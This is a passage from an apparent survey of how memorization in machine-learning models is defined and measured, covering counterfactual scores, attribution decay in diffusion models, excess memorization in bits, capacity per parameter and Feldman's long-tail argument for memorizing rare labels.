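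They estimated this for three collections of about 2.1 million documents each. On each collection, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents, so roughly 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, an announcement in all capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28, and one of many nearly identical automated notices about stock options scored 0.036. The hardest documents also had low scores, because even the models that trained on them could not predict them. A low score can therefore mean either that models could predict the document without training on it or that they failed to learn it.

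The RealNews models correctly predicted 47.59% of tokens in their training documents and 31.09% in new ones. By the same argument as for labels, the average score should be about the difference, 0.165. This fits the distribution that Zhang and colleagues found: 85% of documents never scored above 0.2, but only 0.5% stayed below 0.1 throughout training, so the models had memorized a little of almost every document. These levels probably don't carry over to large models, because the RealNews models went through their data 60 times, far more than is usual for large models, and scores rose with each pass.

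### Contextual memorization

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that the counterfactual score still counts some ordinary learning as memorization. They follow a model's loss on a string s over successive passes through the data, called epochs, and do the same for a model that trains without s. The second model's loss on s first falls, as it learns the language, and then rises, as it starts to memorize other strings. Let L_in(e) and L_out(e) be the two losses at epoch e. Once L_in has dropped below the relevant threshold, the scores are

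counterfactual = (L_out(e) − L_in(e)) / L_out(e)

contextual = (lowest L_out − L_in(e)) / lowest L_out

Suppose the loss on s of the model trained without s falls to its lowest value, 1.0, at epoch 5 and rises to 1.5 by epoch 20. If the model trained with s has a loss of 0.75 at epoch 20, the counterfactual score is 0.5 and the contextual score is 0.25. Half of the counterfactual score comes from the model without s getting worse after epoch 5. The lowest loss is never higher than the loss at a given epoch, so the contextual score never exceeds the counterfactual one, and contextual memorization never begins earlier. The contextual standard is strict and may be too strict, because the best epoch differs from string to string and no single model trained without the strings would do this well on all of them.

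Ghosh and colleagues tested the definitions by fine-tuning the open language model Mistral-7B on strings from artificial grammars. They followed three strings that occurred with different frequencies. If a string counts as memorized once its loss falls below 0.2, the model memorized the most frequent string first, at epoch 6, and the others at epochs 10 and 12. The counterfactual and contextual scores reversed this order. A frequent string shares many of its grammatical rules with other strings, so a model can predict it fairly well without having seen it, and training on the string itself takes longer to improve the prediction.

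The definitions also gave opposite results for the effect of more data, at least in this setting. As the training set grew from 16 to 1,024 strings, the model got better at new strings, and more of the training strings fell below the fixed threshold and so counted as memorized. But counterfactual and contextual memorization went down.

### Copies and rare examples

Repeated text is the most serious problem for these scores. Suppose a text appears k times in the training data and a model can recite it if it trained on at least one copy. If k is 2 or more, leaving out a single copy changes nothing, so the exact score is zero even though the model can recite the text. Training models on random subsets reduces this problem. If each subset contains a share r of the data, the estimated score is (1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹, the probability that a model lacking one copy also lacks all the others. With subsets of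 25%, the score is 0.75 for two copies, about 0.08 for ten and practically zero for a thousand.

Zhang and colleagues found that, among about 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-duplicate, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39). Output tests tend to show the opposite, since models recite repeated text most readily. Llama 3.1 70B can write out almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, but any single copy would presumably score close to zero if others remained in the training data.

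According to Usynin and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues consider this insensitivity an advantage because they want to find rare information that entered the model through one document. That makes sense for a private letter that appears on one web page, but the test is wrong for a bestseller that appears on thousands, because its author wants to know whether the model contains the book, regardless of which copy it came from.

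One remedy is to leave out every copy together, as Ghosh and colleagues did with their strings. With web data, this means deciding what counts as a copy, since a famous text also appears in quotations, translations and slightly altered versions. Differential privacy has the same difficulty, because it also compares training with and without one unit of data. The table applies both versions of the comparison, leaving out one copy and leaving out every copy, to one image and the five texts on which the output tests disagreed. It assumes that the model gets each one right, and its verdicts follow from the definitions, not from experiments.

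| Example | Leaving out one copy | Leaving out every copy |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers from 1 to 1,000 | not memorized | not memorized |
| The first 1,000 digits of pi | not memorized | memorized |
| A national anthem | not memorized | memorized |
| "John Doe" after "The murder was committed by" | not memorized | not memorized |
| A phone number that appears once | memorized | memorized |
| The only photograph of a rare bird, with its correct label | memorized | memorized |

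Leaving out every copy gives the expected answer for all five texts, including the counting sequence, which most of the output tests got wrong. The bird photograph is a harder case. A model trained on it can name the species, and perhaps recognize it in other photographs, but nobody could redraw the picture from a classifier's label. The high score correctly indicates that the model learned the label from that photograph, but it isn't evidence of copying. Similarly, if only one document explains an unusual notation, a model may predict that document much better after training on it because it has learned the notation.

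Measuring the effect on other examples helps separate such cases from useless ones. Zhang and colleagues define the influence of one training document on another as the difference in accuracy on the second document between models trained with and without the first. Among their examples, the highest influence, 0.378, is between two copies of one article whose web addresses differed only in "http" and "https". Two differently worded reports of one ice hockey game had an influence of 0.067. Documents with memorization scores above 0.4 tended to have less influence on others, possibly because many were badly formatted text that taught the model nothing useful for other documents. Feldman and Zhang used the same idea to test whether memorizing rare images makes classifiers more accurate.

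An example's score therefore depends on the training method and the rest of the data. The same photograph of a bird may score 0.9 in a set of 10,000 images and 0.1 in a set of ten million that includes other photographs of the same species. More passes through the data raise the scores, as the RealNews experiment showed. Because the score is continuous, any line between memorized and not memorized is a threshold that researchers choose for convenience. Feldman suggests 0.5, while Feldman and Zhang used 0.25. The score is also an average over many training runs, so it can't establish whether a particular model has memorized an example.

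### Models that share no training data

A stronger comparison changes all the training data at once. If two models with no training examples in common produce the same output, that output can't depend on the particular examples either one saw. Kadkhodaie and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. They divided a collection of face photographs into sets with no images in common, trained one model on each, and started both models from the same noise. With small training sets, each model reproduced faces from its own set. With about 100,000 images each, the two models produced nearly the same face, which was in neither set.

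*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) tries to explain the change by treating a diffusion model as a landscape in which probable images lie low and improbable ones high, and generating an image resembles rolling downhill. In a toy version, the training data are points on a circle. With 2 points, each is at the bottom of its own pit, and the model can only reproduce those points. With about 9, extra pits appear where there is no training point. With 1,000, the pits merge into a continuous ring, and the model can produce any point on the circle.

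Pham found the same sequence in four image collections. As the training set grew, the share of generated images that were close to a training image fell. At intermediate sizes, the model also repeatedly generated a small share of "spurious" images that were not in the training data. These are neither copies nor free variations. Larger networks needed more data before they stopped storing images, so the transition depends on network size as well as training set size.

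Agreement between models trained on disjoint data is good evidence that both have learned something about the source of the data. It is weaker evidence against copying, because datasets with no files in common may still share content. If each half of a web crawl contains the national anthem, both models will recite it, and the test will count this as generalization. A model can also pass the test on almost all of its outputs and still copy a few training images.

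### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford (2026) apply the leave-one-out idea to generated images in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. They ask how a generated image would have looked if one unit of the training data had been missing, with the starting noise and any prompt unchanged. A unit can be a single image, all images of one person or all works by one artist. They repeat this for every unit and call the largest change the counterfactual radius. If the radius is small, no single unit made much difference to the image.

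Retraining for every unit would have taken too much computation, so Dai and Gifford built models that can lose a unit without retraining. Each model is an ensemble of smaller diffusion models, or components, that trained separately on different parts of the data, and it averages their predictions at each step. Every unit gets its own code of 0s and 1s, with one digit for each component, and trains only the components marked 1. To remove a unit, they switch off every component that trained on it. Every other unit still has at least one active component, because all codes are different and contain the same number of 1s. The number of components needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, and 20 components are enough for 184,756 units.

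They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, following a power law, whether they measured the change in pixels or in the content of the image. They call this attribution decay. An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match in the training data was *Man in Prayer*, a painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the ensemble produced a clearly different picture. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was a landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing everything by Jones left that picture largely unchanged.

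The result held when Dai and Gifford retrained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch on handwritten digits. The radius again fell as the training set grew from 256 to 1,024 images. It also fell when they removed the same proportion of the data each time, which rules out the explanation that one unit just becomes a smaller part of a larger set. But the retraining check is small, and the evidence on artists comes from only two ensembles. Averaging many separately trained components may also reduce memorization compared with a single large network. The paper's conclusion that attribution is practically impossible for today's commercial models is an extrapolation, since some of them were trained on about a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble.

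In a version of the experiment where every pixel was either black or white, so that images could match exactly, 14 of 3,731 generated digits (0.4%) stayed identical whichever unit was missing. Each of the others changed when at least one unit was missing, so calling it unattributable means choosing how much change to ignore.

The result has drawn attention for its possible use in copyright disputes. Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access", meaning that a developer might use it to deny that the output depended on a particular work. The university's press release, *When AI art has no author* (WebWire), quotes Gifford as saying that such models "are not simply copying what they are fed". In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), Dai calls it ironic that "the more infringement you do,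 the less infringing the output is". Yavuz also asked him whether a model could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if its data included none of Hockney's work. Dai thought it could, if the data contained traces of the painting, such as parodies or glimpses of it in other images.

The Hockney example shows why a small radius isn't evidence against copying. A generated image could closely copy the painting and still not change when any one artist's works are removed, because other people's images of the painting remain. Dai and Gifford suspect that this kind of redundancy causes attribution decay, and that removing duplicates, which usually reduces copying, might make outputs easier to attribute. An output can also depend on a group of artists without depending on any one member. If ten artists share a style, removing any one may change nothing, while removing all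 ten may change the picture completely. The paper allows for attribution to larger groups of this kind.

Dai and Gifford acknowledge that commercial models sometimes produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million in earlier research. They suggest that a developer could generate images until one has a small enough radius and offer it as guaranteed to be unattributable. That filter would catch a copy of an image that appears only once in the training data, but it could let through a copy of one that many different people had posted.

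## Information about the data and information about its source

Retraining can show that a model depends on a particular example, but not whether the model kept something useful from it or only an accidental detail. Another approach is to classify the information in a model by what it describes. Some of the information in a training sample describes the source that produced it and also helps with new cases from that source, while the rest describes only that sample. If we could count the bits of each kind in a model, we would have a boundary between generalization and memorization that requires no prompt or threshold.

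### Excess memorization

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, define memorization by subtraction:

excess memorization = I(model; data) − I(model; source)

We imagine that a source is drawn at random from a known range of possible sources, that it generates the training data, and that the training method turns the data into a model. I(model; data) is the number of bits of information the model contains about its training data, from English grammar to a typo on one page. I(model; source) is the number of bits it contains about the source, and training on any other large sample from the same source would have given it much the same information. The difference is the information the model contains about this particular sample.

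The subtraction works because of the chain rule for information. What a model reveals about the source and the data together equals what it reveals about the source, plus what it adds about the data for someone who already knows the source. It also equals what the model reveals about the data, plus what it adds about the source for someone who already knows the data. This last addition is zero, because the training method sees the source only through the data. Setting the two sums equal gives

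I(model; data | source) = I(model; data) − I(model; source)

where the bar means "for someone who knows".

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) defines excess memorization using an observer who knows the source completely but not which sample was drawn from it. Excess memorization is how much seeing the model reduces this observer's uncertainty about the sample. A learner that already knew the source could ignore the data and output the best possible predictor, and its excess memorization would be zero.

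Suppose each record in a dataset is a string of 140 bits. The first 100 bits are a hidden pattern, the same in every record, and the other 40 come from fresh coin flips. The pattern is the source. It could be any of 2¹⁰⁰ strings, so it contains 100 bits.

| What the model stores | I(model; data) | I(model; source) | Excess memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One whole record | 140 | 100 | 40 |
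| The 40 random bits of one record | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1,000 whole records | 40,100 | 100 | 40,000 |
| The pattern, and whether one record has an odd number of 1s | 101 | 100 | 1 |

A model that stores only the pattern and a model that stores a whole record predict a new record equally well. Each gets 100 bits right and has to guess the other 40, so accuracy on new records can't distinguish them, but the excess can. The last row shows that an excess bit need not be a copy of anything, since knowing that a record has an odd number of 1s does not reveal any single bit of it.

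The example assumes that the learner knows where the pattern is. If the pattern's 100 positions are scattered through the record, a learner with one record can't tell pattern from noise and may have to keep everything. With two records, it can drop about half of the random positions, because the records differ there. With ten records, a random position matches across all ten only once in 512 cases, so the learner can drop almost all of them. More data can therefore reduce excess memorization, and Feldman and colleagues use this to derive lower bounds for several learning problems.

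For a fixed source, excess memorization also limits the generalization gap. Feldman and colleagues trace this idea to work on data analysis by Russo and Zou, among others. In the standard bound, for errors between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most √(I × ln 2 / 2n), where I is the excess in bits and n is the number of examples. A classifier with 1,000 excess bits and 50,000 training examples has an expected gap of at most about 8 points. The network that fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 had a gap of 90 points, which implies at least 117,000 excess bits. This is plausible because the 50,000 random labels contain about 166,000 bits. The formula can't be used to test for memorization, however, since GPT-2 memorized passages despite its small gap.

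A large excess also does not mean that anyone can extract the data. A model could hold a record in scrambled form along with the key, and all 40 bits would still count. Brown and colleagues note that their results concern information and do not settle whether an efficient attacker could recover the training data.

### Counting bits with random strings

Applying the formula to a language model requires a description of the source of its training data, and nobody has one for English text. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris et al., final version published in 2026) avoids this problem by training models on random strings, whose source is known exactly. No string helps to predict another, so there is nothing to generalize. The paper calls any information a model stores about these strings "unintended memorization", its counterpart of excess memorization.

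Morris and colleagues measure how much a model has memorized from the probabilities it assigns to text. A model that has stored a text gives it a higher probability and so needs fewer bits to encode it. If a random string contains 704 bits and the trained model encodes it in 4, the model holds 700 bits about that string. These savings are added up over all the training strings. As the number of strings grows, the total eventually stops rising, and dividing that maximum by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity per parameter. For GPT-style models, they estimate it at about 3.6 bits.

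The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, which at 3.6 bits each could hold 5.4 billion bits, or about 0.7 gigabytes. Even if English contains only about one bit per character, the model's 40 gigabytes of training text hold some 40 billion bits, over seven times what it could store. GPT-2 therefore can't have memorized most of its training data, though it has plenty of room for the hundreds of passages extracted from it.

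*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) shows how the measure separates learning about a source from storing a sample. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained on top of a finished model. The random sequences in this study contain 704 bits each, but the unmodified model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, needed about 1,068 bits to encode one because it assigns most of its probability to ordinary text. With an adapter trained on the largest dataset, the model needed only about 840 bits, even for random sequences it had never seen, so the adapter had learned what random tokens look like in general. The measure counted zero memorization because no training sequence took fewer than 704 bits to encode.

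The measure is a little too strict because it assigns zero to any sequence that the model has partly learned but not well enough to get below 704 bits. Capacities calculated this way are therefore lower bounds.

### Why capacity estimates differ

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, report a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge. They invented up to 20 million people and assigned each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work at random. They then trained models on short biographies containing these facts and calculated the minimum number of bits that must be stored to match each model's accuracy on them.

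The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that a fact takes up nearly twice as much space as a random string with the same number of bits. Morris and colleagues count every bit that helps a model predict an exact sequence of tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li randomly reworded each biography every time it appeared in their main dataset, so storing the wording did not help and only the facts counted. The model also had to learn to read and write the sentences, which did not count toward its score. After further training, it could use the facts in new forms, such as answering "What is Anya Forger's birthday", which Allen-Zhu and Li explicitly distinguish from word-for-word memorization.

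Capacity also depends on training. Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small models on random facts for up to 40,000 passes and tuned the training settings far more thoroughly than earlier studies had. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on strings of coin flips, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels.

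| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | strings of random tokens | about 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts, one token per name | 2.04 to 2.19 for datasets of 1,560 facts or more |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts in invented biographies, each seen 1,000 times | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | the same, each seen 100 times | about 1 |
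| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | random sequences, in an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.00, possibly more |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | about 0.78 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | random strings of 100 bits | about 0.5 to 1 |

Estimates of how many bits a model memorizes per parameter depend on which parameters are counted. The largest dataset of Basareh and colleagues has 49,920 facts, which contain about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that learned them all had only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token. Counting only those parameters gives about 150 bits per parameter, but the table holds 99% of the model's parameters, and including it gives about 2.2. In their estimate, Nguyen and colleagues count a string as 100 memorized bits once the model predicts 90% of its bits correctly, although at exactly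 90% accuracy the model may hold only about 53 bits.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter into a range of 2 to 4, which it uses to relate a model's size to the number of facts it can recall. This relationship is sound as a rough guide, since every study that varied model size found that larger models store more. But facts share a model's capacity with everything else it learns, so capacity measured only on facts is a poor guide to how many facts a commercial model holds. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each fact still appeared 100 times. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

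Nguyen and colleagues also found an effect that the subtraction misses. When they replaced all the strings with new ones halfway through training, accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after seeing them once. The strings were coin flips, so the old ones could not help predict the new ones. The models had learned how to memorize. Any other set of coin flips would presumably have taught the same skill, so the skill contains almost no information about the sample, and it contains none about the source, which was fixed from the start. A model can therefore become more capable through training without either term in the formula growing.

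### When the data exceed the capacity

A model trained on real text can both memorize and generalize, and Morris and colleagues tracked the balance between the two as they increased the amount of training data. The models memorized until their capacity was full. With more data, unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize. In the 2025 version of the paper, they called this "grokking", which usually means that a model suddenly generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. Here the change comes from adding data, not from training for longer.

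Extending the record example suggests why memorization should fall, and not just level off. Suppose the source has 1,000 different patterns of 100 bits, and each record combines one of them, chosen at random, with 40 random bits. If we ignore the space needed for lookup, a model with room for 50,000 bits can store about 400 records in full. These records use about 330 different patterns, which take up 33,000 bits, and their noise takes up another 16,000.

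With more records, the model doesn't have room for all the noise and all the patterns. Storing one bit of noise saves one bit in encoding the training data, while storing one bit of a pattern that two records share saves two. By about 1,700 records, some 500 patterns have appeared at least twice, and these alone fill the model, so the best use of its capacity is to store no noise at all. Its excess memorization has then fallen from 16,000 bits to zero, apart from what the selection of patterns reveals about the sample.

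The example depends on there being more shared structure than the model can hold. If the source had a single pattern, the model would store it in 100 bits and fill the remaining 49,900 with noise, however much data it was trained on. English text is probably closer to the case with many patterns, because it has a long supply of increasingly rare regularities. Real training also doesn't make the best use of capacity, which is one reason models still memorize some passages verbatim when their data far exceed their capacity. Storing a passage that appears hundreds of times also reduces the training loss on every copy, as storing a shared pattern does.

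### Arbitrary and systematic facts

Whether a fact takes up a model's capacity depends on whether it follows from something else. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), by Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, takes up a distinction that Kalai and Vempala made in 2024 between arbitrary and systematic facts. A model can learn an arbitrary fact only by observing it, because no rule determines, for example, that Stephen King published *The Shining* in 1977. A systematic fact, such as that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, follows from rules, so a model can get it right without having seen it.

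Birth dates are arbitrary, so a model has to store each one separately. A span of 100 years contains about 36,500 dates, so one person's birth date takes about 15 bits, and a thousand people's take about 15,000. At 2 bits per parameter, one date takes up about eight parameters. The day of the week on which the person was born takes no extra storage if the model can calculate it from the date. Otherwise, the model would have to store the weekday too, using a little under 3 bits per person.

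Basareh and colleagues tested whether trained models exploit rules of this kind. In one dataset, every relation worked in both directions, as "sibling of" does. In another, a third of the facts followed from two others, just as someone's mother's parent is their grandparent. With 360 or more facts, models needed less width to learn these datasets perfectly than to learn the same number of unrelated facts, but only when the researchers tuned the training thoroughly. When they tuned just the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had, models needed the same width for all three kinds of data. Those models presumably stored derivable facts as if they were arbitrary, so a model may fail to exploit a rule that its data follow.

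The distinction is also one of degree. If a model knows someone's year of birth, the exact date costs only about 8.5 more bits. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that scientific discoveries belong to neither category. They trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties and checked the proposals against materials reported after the models' training data ended. The training data made some unseen formulas more plausible than others but did not settle which were right. If a candidate has an even chance of being true, finding out adds one bit, far less than a birth date but more than a theorem. (Kalai and Vempala also used the share of facts that appear only once in the training data to derive a lower limit on how often a model hallucinates.)

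### Choosing the source

The definition of excess memorization assumes that the source of the data is drawn at random from a known range of possible sources, but all existing texts come from one world. To use the definition, someone has to decide what belongs to the source, and the boundary between generalization and memorization depends on that decision.

Suppose a model knows that Ada Lovelace was born on 10 December 1815. If we take the source to be the real world and its history, nearly all the encyclopedias and biographies it might have produced would give the same date. An observer who knows this source already knows the date and learns nothing about it from the model, so the fact counts as knowledge, with zero excess. If we instead take the source to be the English language together with general facts about people, such as how birth dates are distributed, Lovelace's date is a random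 detail of the sample. The same stored fact then adds about 15 bits of excess, although the model and its answers are unchanged.

Researchers have classified random facts both ways. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments treat random biographical details as "knowledge", while Morris and colleagues treat random strings as unintended memorization, though neither a random birth date nor a random string can be predicted. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) includes random facts in the "world state" that generates the training data, along with the world's general structure, but measures a model's memorization by how much information the model has about those facts. If the whole world state were the source, the subtraction formula would count the same information as zero excess.

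The definition is useless if the source is chosen at either extreme. If the source can produce only this dataset, the informed observer already knows every word, and no model can memorize anything. If the source picks every token uniformly at random, then knowing English spelling counts as memorization. The useful choices lie between these extremes, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use.

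The table applies two intermediate choices to Lovelace's birth date and to the texts on which the other definitions disagreed. The verdicts follow from the definition, not from experiments, and rest on the assumption that the model has stored or can produce each text.

| Text | Source includes only grammar and arithmetic | Source also includes whatever is widely published |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers from 1 to 1,000 | not memorized | not memorized |
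| The first 1,000 digits of pi | not memorized | not memorized |
| A national anthem | memorized | not memorized |
| "John Doe" after "The murder was committed by" | unclear, since the placeholder may count as part of English | not memorized |
| A phone number that appears once | memorized | memorized |
| Ada Lovelace's date of birth | memorized | not memorized |

Mutual information gives an odd result for pi because it ignores how hard a calculation is. An observer who can calculate the digits learns nothing from a model that recites them, even if the model has stored every one. Mutual information gives the expected result for the phone number, which no rule generates and no widely published text contains.

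In practice, the choice is made by picking a reference model. To measure unintended memorization on real text, Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a larger one that has seen far more text and stands in for the source. Suppose the trained model encodes a passage in 30 bits. If a weak reference model needs 120 bits, the measured memorization is 90 bits, some of which may be ordinary knowledge that the weak model lacks. If a stronger reference model needs 50 bits, the measured memorization is 20 bits. The conclusion about pi also changes if the reference model can't calculate the digits. Such a model needs about 3,300 bits for 1,000 digits, so the model that recites them would count as having memorized them.

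A strong reference model can also hide copying. If it has memorized a bestselling novel, a second model that reproduces the novel needs no fewer bits than the reference does, so its measured memorization is zero. The same happens with a phone number if the page it comes from is in the reference model's training data. Testing for leaks of private data therefore requires a reference model that was not trained on those data, including copies on other pages, while measuring how much a model has learned about the world requires one trained on as much data as possible.

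## Why accuracy on rare cases can require memorized labels

In the paper that defined label memorization, Feldman argued that when rare cases make up much of the data, the most accurate learner has to memorize labels that it saw only once. Many of these labels will turn out to be useless, because the example is mislabelled or so odd that nothing like it will come up again, but the learner can't tell in advance which ones. On this argument, the classical advice to keep a model too simple to fit such examples can reduce accuracy.

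### The premises

Feldman treats the data as a collection of subpopulations, which are groups of similar cases, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. His argument needs five premises:

- The frequencies of the subpopulations have a long tail, so the many rare ones together make up a large share of the data.
- The learner can't predict a subpopulation's label well until it has seen an example from it.
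- A single example does not reveal whether its subpopulation is merely rare or so rare that it will practically never come up again.
- Whatever label the learner predicts for one member of a subpopulation, it tends to predict for the other members too.
- The goal is to get average accuracy on new cases as close as possible to the best that any learner could reach.

There is good evidence for the long tail in image data. In SUN, a collection of photographed scenes, a few kinds of object appear very often and most appear rarely. The same is true within a single kind of object, such as a bus, where a few views are common and many others are rare. Data sets with more than 10,000 fine-grained labels also have long tails. The subpopulations need not match categories that people would name, because they depend on how the learner represents its inputs.

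Suppose a set of 50,000 training images contains one picture of an owl from behind. If about one in 50,000 test images also shows an owl from behind, memorizing the label "owl" for this picture adds about 1/50,000 to the learner's accuracy, and thousands of such gains add up. If the picture is a one-off that won't recur, memorizing its label gains nothing. The learner can't tell these cases apart from a single picture, so it has to memorize both kinds to get the gains.

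### The theorem

In Feldman's model, there are N subpopulations. Chance picks a frequency for each of them from a fixed list, and dividing by the total makes the frequencies add up to 1. A separate random draw determines the labels, and all members of a subpopulation share one label. The learner then gets n examples. For every possible training set, the theorem says that

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁m₁ + τ₂m₂ + … + τₙmₙ

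where mₖ is the number of subpopulations that appear exactly k times in the training set and that the learner still mislabels. The cost of each such mistake is

τₖ = E[αᵏ⁺¹(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ] / E[αᵏ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

where E is the average over the possible frequencies α of a subpopulation. The most important of these costs is τ₁, the price of failing to fit a singleton, which is an example that is the only one from its subpopulation.

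The proof begins with the fact that chance picks frequencies and labels separately, so the labels give no information about how common a subpopulation is. A subpopulation of frequency α appears k times among n examples with a probability proportional to αᵏ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. By Bayes' rule, τₖ is therefore the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared k times. (Strictly, the counts of the other subpopulations also carry some information, because all the frequencies must add up to 1, but the effect is small when there are many subpopulations and none dominates.)

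The learner's expected error is the sum, over all subpopulations, of each one's expected frequency times the chance that the learner mislabels it. For subpopulations in the training set, the best learner repeats the label it saw and makes no mistakes. For the others, it picks the most probable label. Any other learner does no better on the subpopulations it has not seen, and its expected error rises by τₖ for each subpopulation that it saw k times and mislabels. The best strategy does not depend on the list of frequencies.

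The theorem is about fitting labels, which requires memorization only when the rest of the data isn't enough to predict them. Suppose there are ten equally likely labels and the other examples give no clue to a singleton's label, so a learner that doesn't memorize is right 10% of the time. A learner whose memorization scores never exceed 0.5 then gets at most 60% of the singletons right, and each one it gets wrong adds τ₁ to its expected error.

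Because exact repeats are rare in photographs and text, the argument needs the premise that predictions carry over from training examples to similar ones. Changing a classifier's answers on just its training images would not affect its error on new ones, so fitting the training images matters only if it also changes the answers on similar images. Feldman measures this effect by a number λ₁ between 0 and 1, which is 1 if the learner treats a singleton and the rest of its subpopulation alike. Each singleton the learner doesn't fit then adds λ₁τ₁ to its expected error.

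A nearest-neighbour classifier has λ₁ = 1 if every image is closer to all members of its own subpopulation than to any outsider. Feldman also proves that λ₁ is close to 1 for some linear classifiers when the data are very high-dimensional and the subpopulations are nearly unrelated. He expects the same for deep networks but has no proof, so this premise rests on experiments for those models.

### A worked example

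Suppose a learner gets n = 1,000 examples. Half of the data comes from 500 subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 each, and the other half from 50,000 subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 each. In a group of m subpopulations that each have frequency α, the expected number of singletons (subpopulations that appear exactly once in the sample) is mnα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹.

| | Frequency 1 in 1,000 | Frequency 1 in 100,000 |
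|---|---|---|
| Subpopulations | 500 | 50,000 |
| Expected singletons | 184 | 495 |
| Most accuracy gained by fitting one | 0.1 points | 0.001 points |
| Most accuracy gained by fitting all | 18.4 points | 0.5 points |

Fitting all 679 singletons gains up to 18.9 points of accuracy, and 18.4 of those points come from the 184 singletons of the more common kind. A learner that could identify these 184 could skip the other 495 and lose only half a point. But each singleton's subpopulation appears only once in the training data, so the learner can't tell the two kinds apart, and any given singleton has a 27% chance (184 in 679) of being the common kind. If the learner memorizes a random half of the singletons, it loses about half of the gain.

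The gain is 18.9 points only if a learner that doesn't memorize gets all these subpopulations wrong. With two equally likely labels, it would guess half correctly, and the gain would be about 9.4 points. The best possible learner also makes many mistakes here, because the subpopulations missing from its training set make up about 68% of the data.

About 92 of the common subpopulations appear exactly twice, compared with two or three of the rare ones, so a subpopulation that appears twice is almost certainly common. Common and rare subpopulations are therefore hardest to tell apart when they appear only once.

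The difficulty remains with more data. With 100,000 examples, each common subpopulation appears about 100 times, and its label is easy to learn. But about 18,400 of the rare subpopulations appear exactly once, and fitting them raises accuracy by up to 18.4 points. With a long tail, some subpopulations always have a frequency near 1/n, and their singletons are the ones worth memorizing. Feldman also proves that if every subpopulation is either much more common or much rarer than 1/n, ignoring the singletons barely reduces accuracy, however many there are.

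Feldman's numerical example follows Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A learner that gets every singleton wrong loses about 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points of accuracy. A learner that guesses among ten equally likely labels gets one in ten singletons right, so it loses about 7 points, on top of the best learner's error of about 15%. With two labels, the loss is about 4 points and the best learner's error is 8.5%.

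### Noisy labels

So far every label has been correct. Feldman extends the theorem to training data with some wrong labels by multiplying the cost of not fitting a singleton by a confidence margin. The margin is the probability that the observed label is correct, given all the data, minus the probability of the most likely alternative. (The printed definition takes the minimum of this difference and zero, but the argument needs the maximum.)

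Suppose there are ten classes and a random label replaces the original in 20% of cases. One replacement in ten is correct by chance, so an observed label has an 82% chance of being correct, and each of the nine alternatives has a 2% chance. The margin between the observed label and any alternative is 0.8, so failing to fit a singleton adds 80% as much expected error as it would without noise. In the worked example, about 122 of the 679 singletons would have wrong labels, and the most accurate learner would memorize those too.

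Memorizing a label can improve accuracy only when the example is a singleton or has few similar examples in the training data. If 100 pictures of the same bird are labeled "robin" and one is labeled "toaster", the learner can infer the right label from the majority, and memorizing "toaster" can only reduce accuracy. So the best learner for noisy data does not fit every label. Feldman suggests that wrong labels in the standard image datasets are few and mostly attached to unusual examples, which would explain why networks tuned for accuracy on these datasets memorize so readily.

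### Testing the theory on image collections

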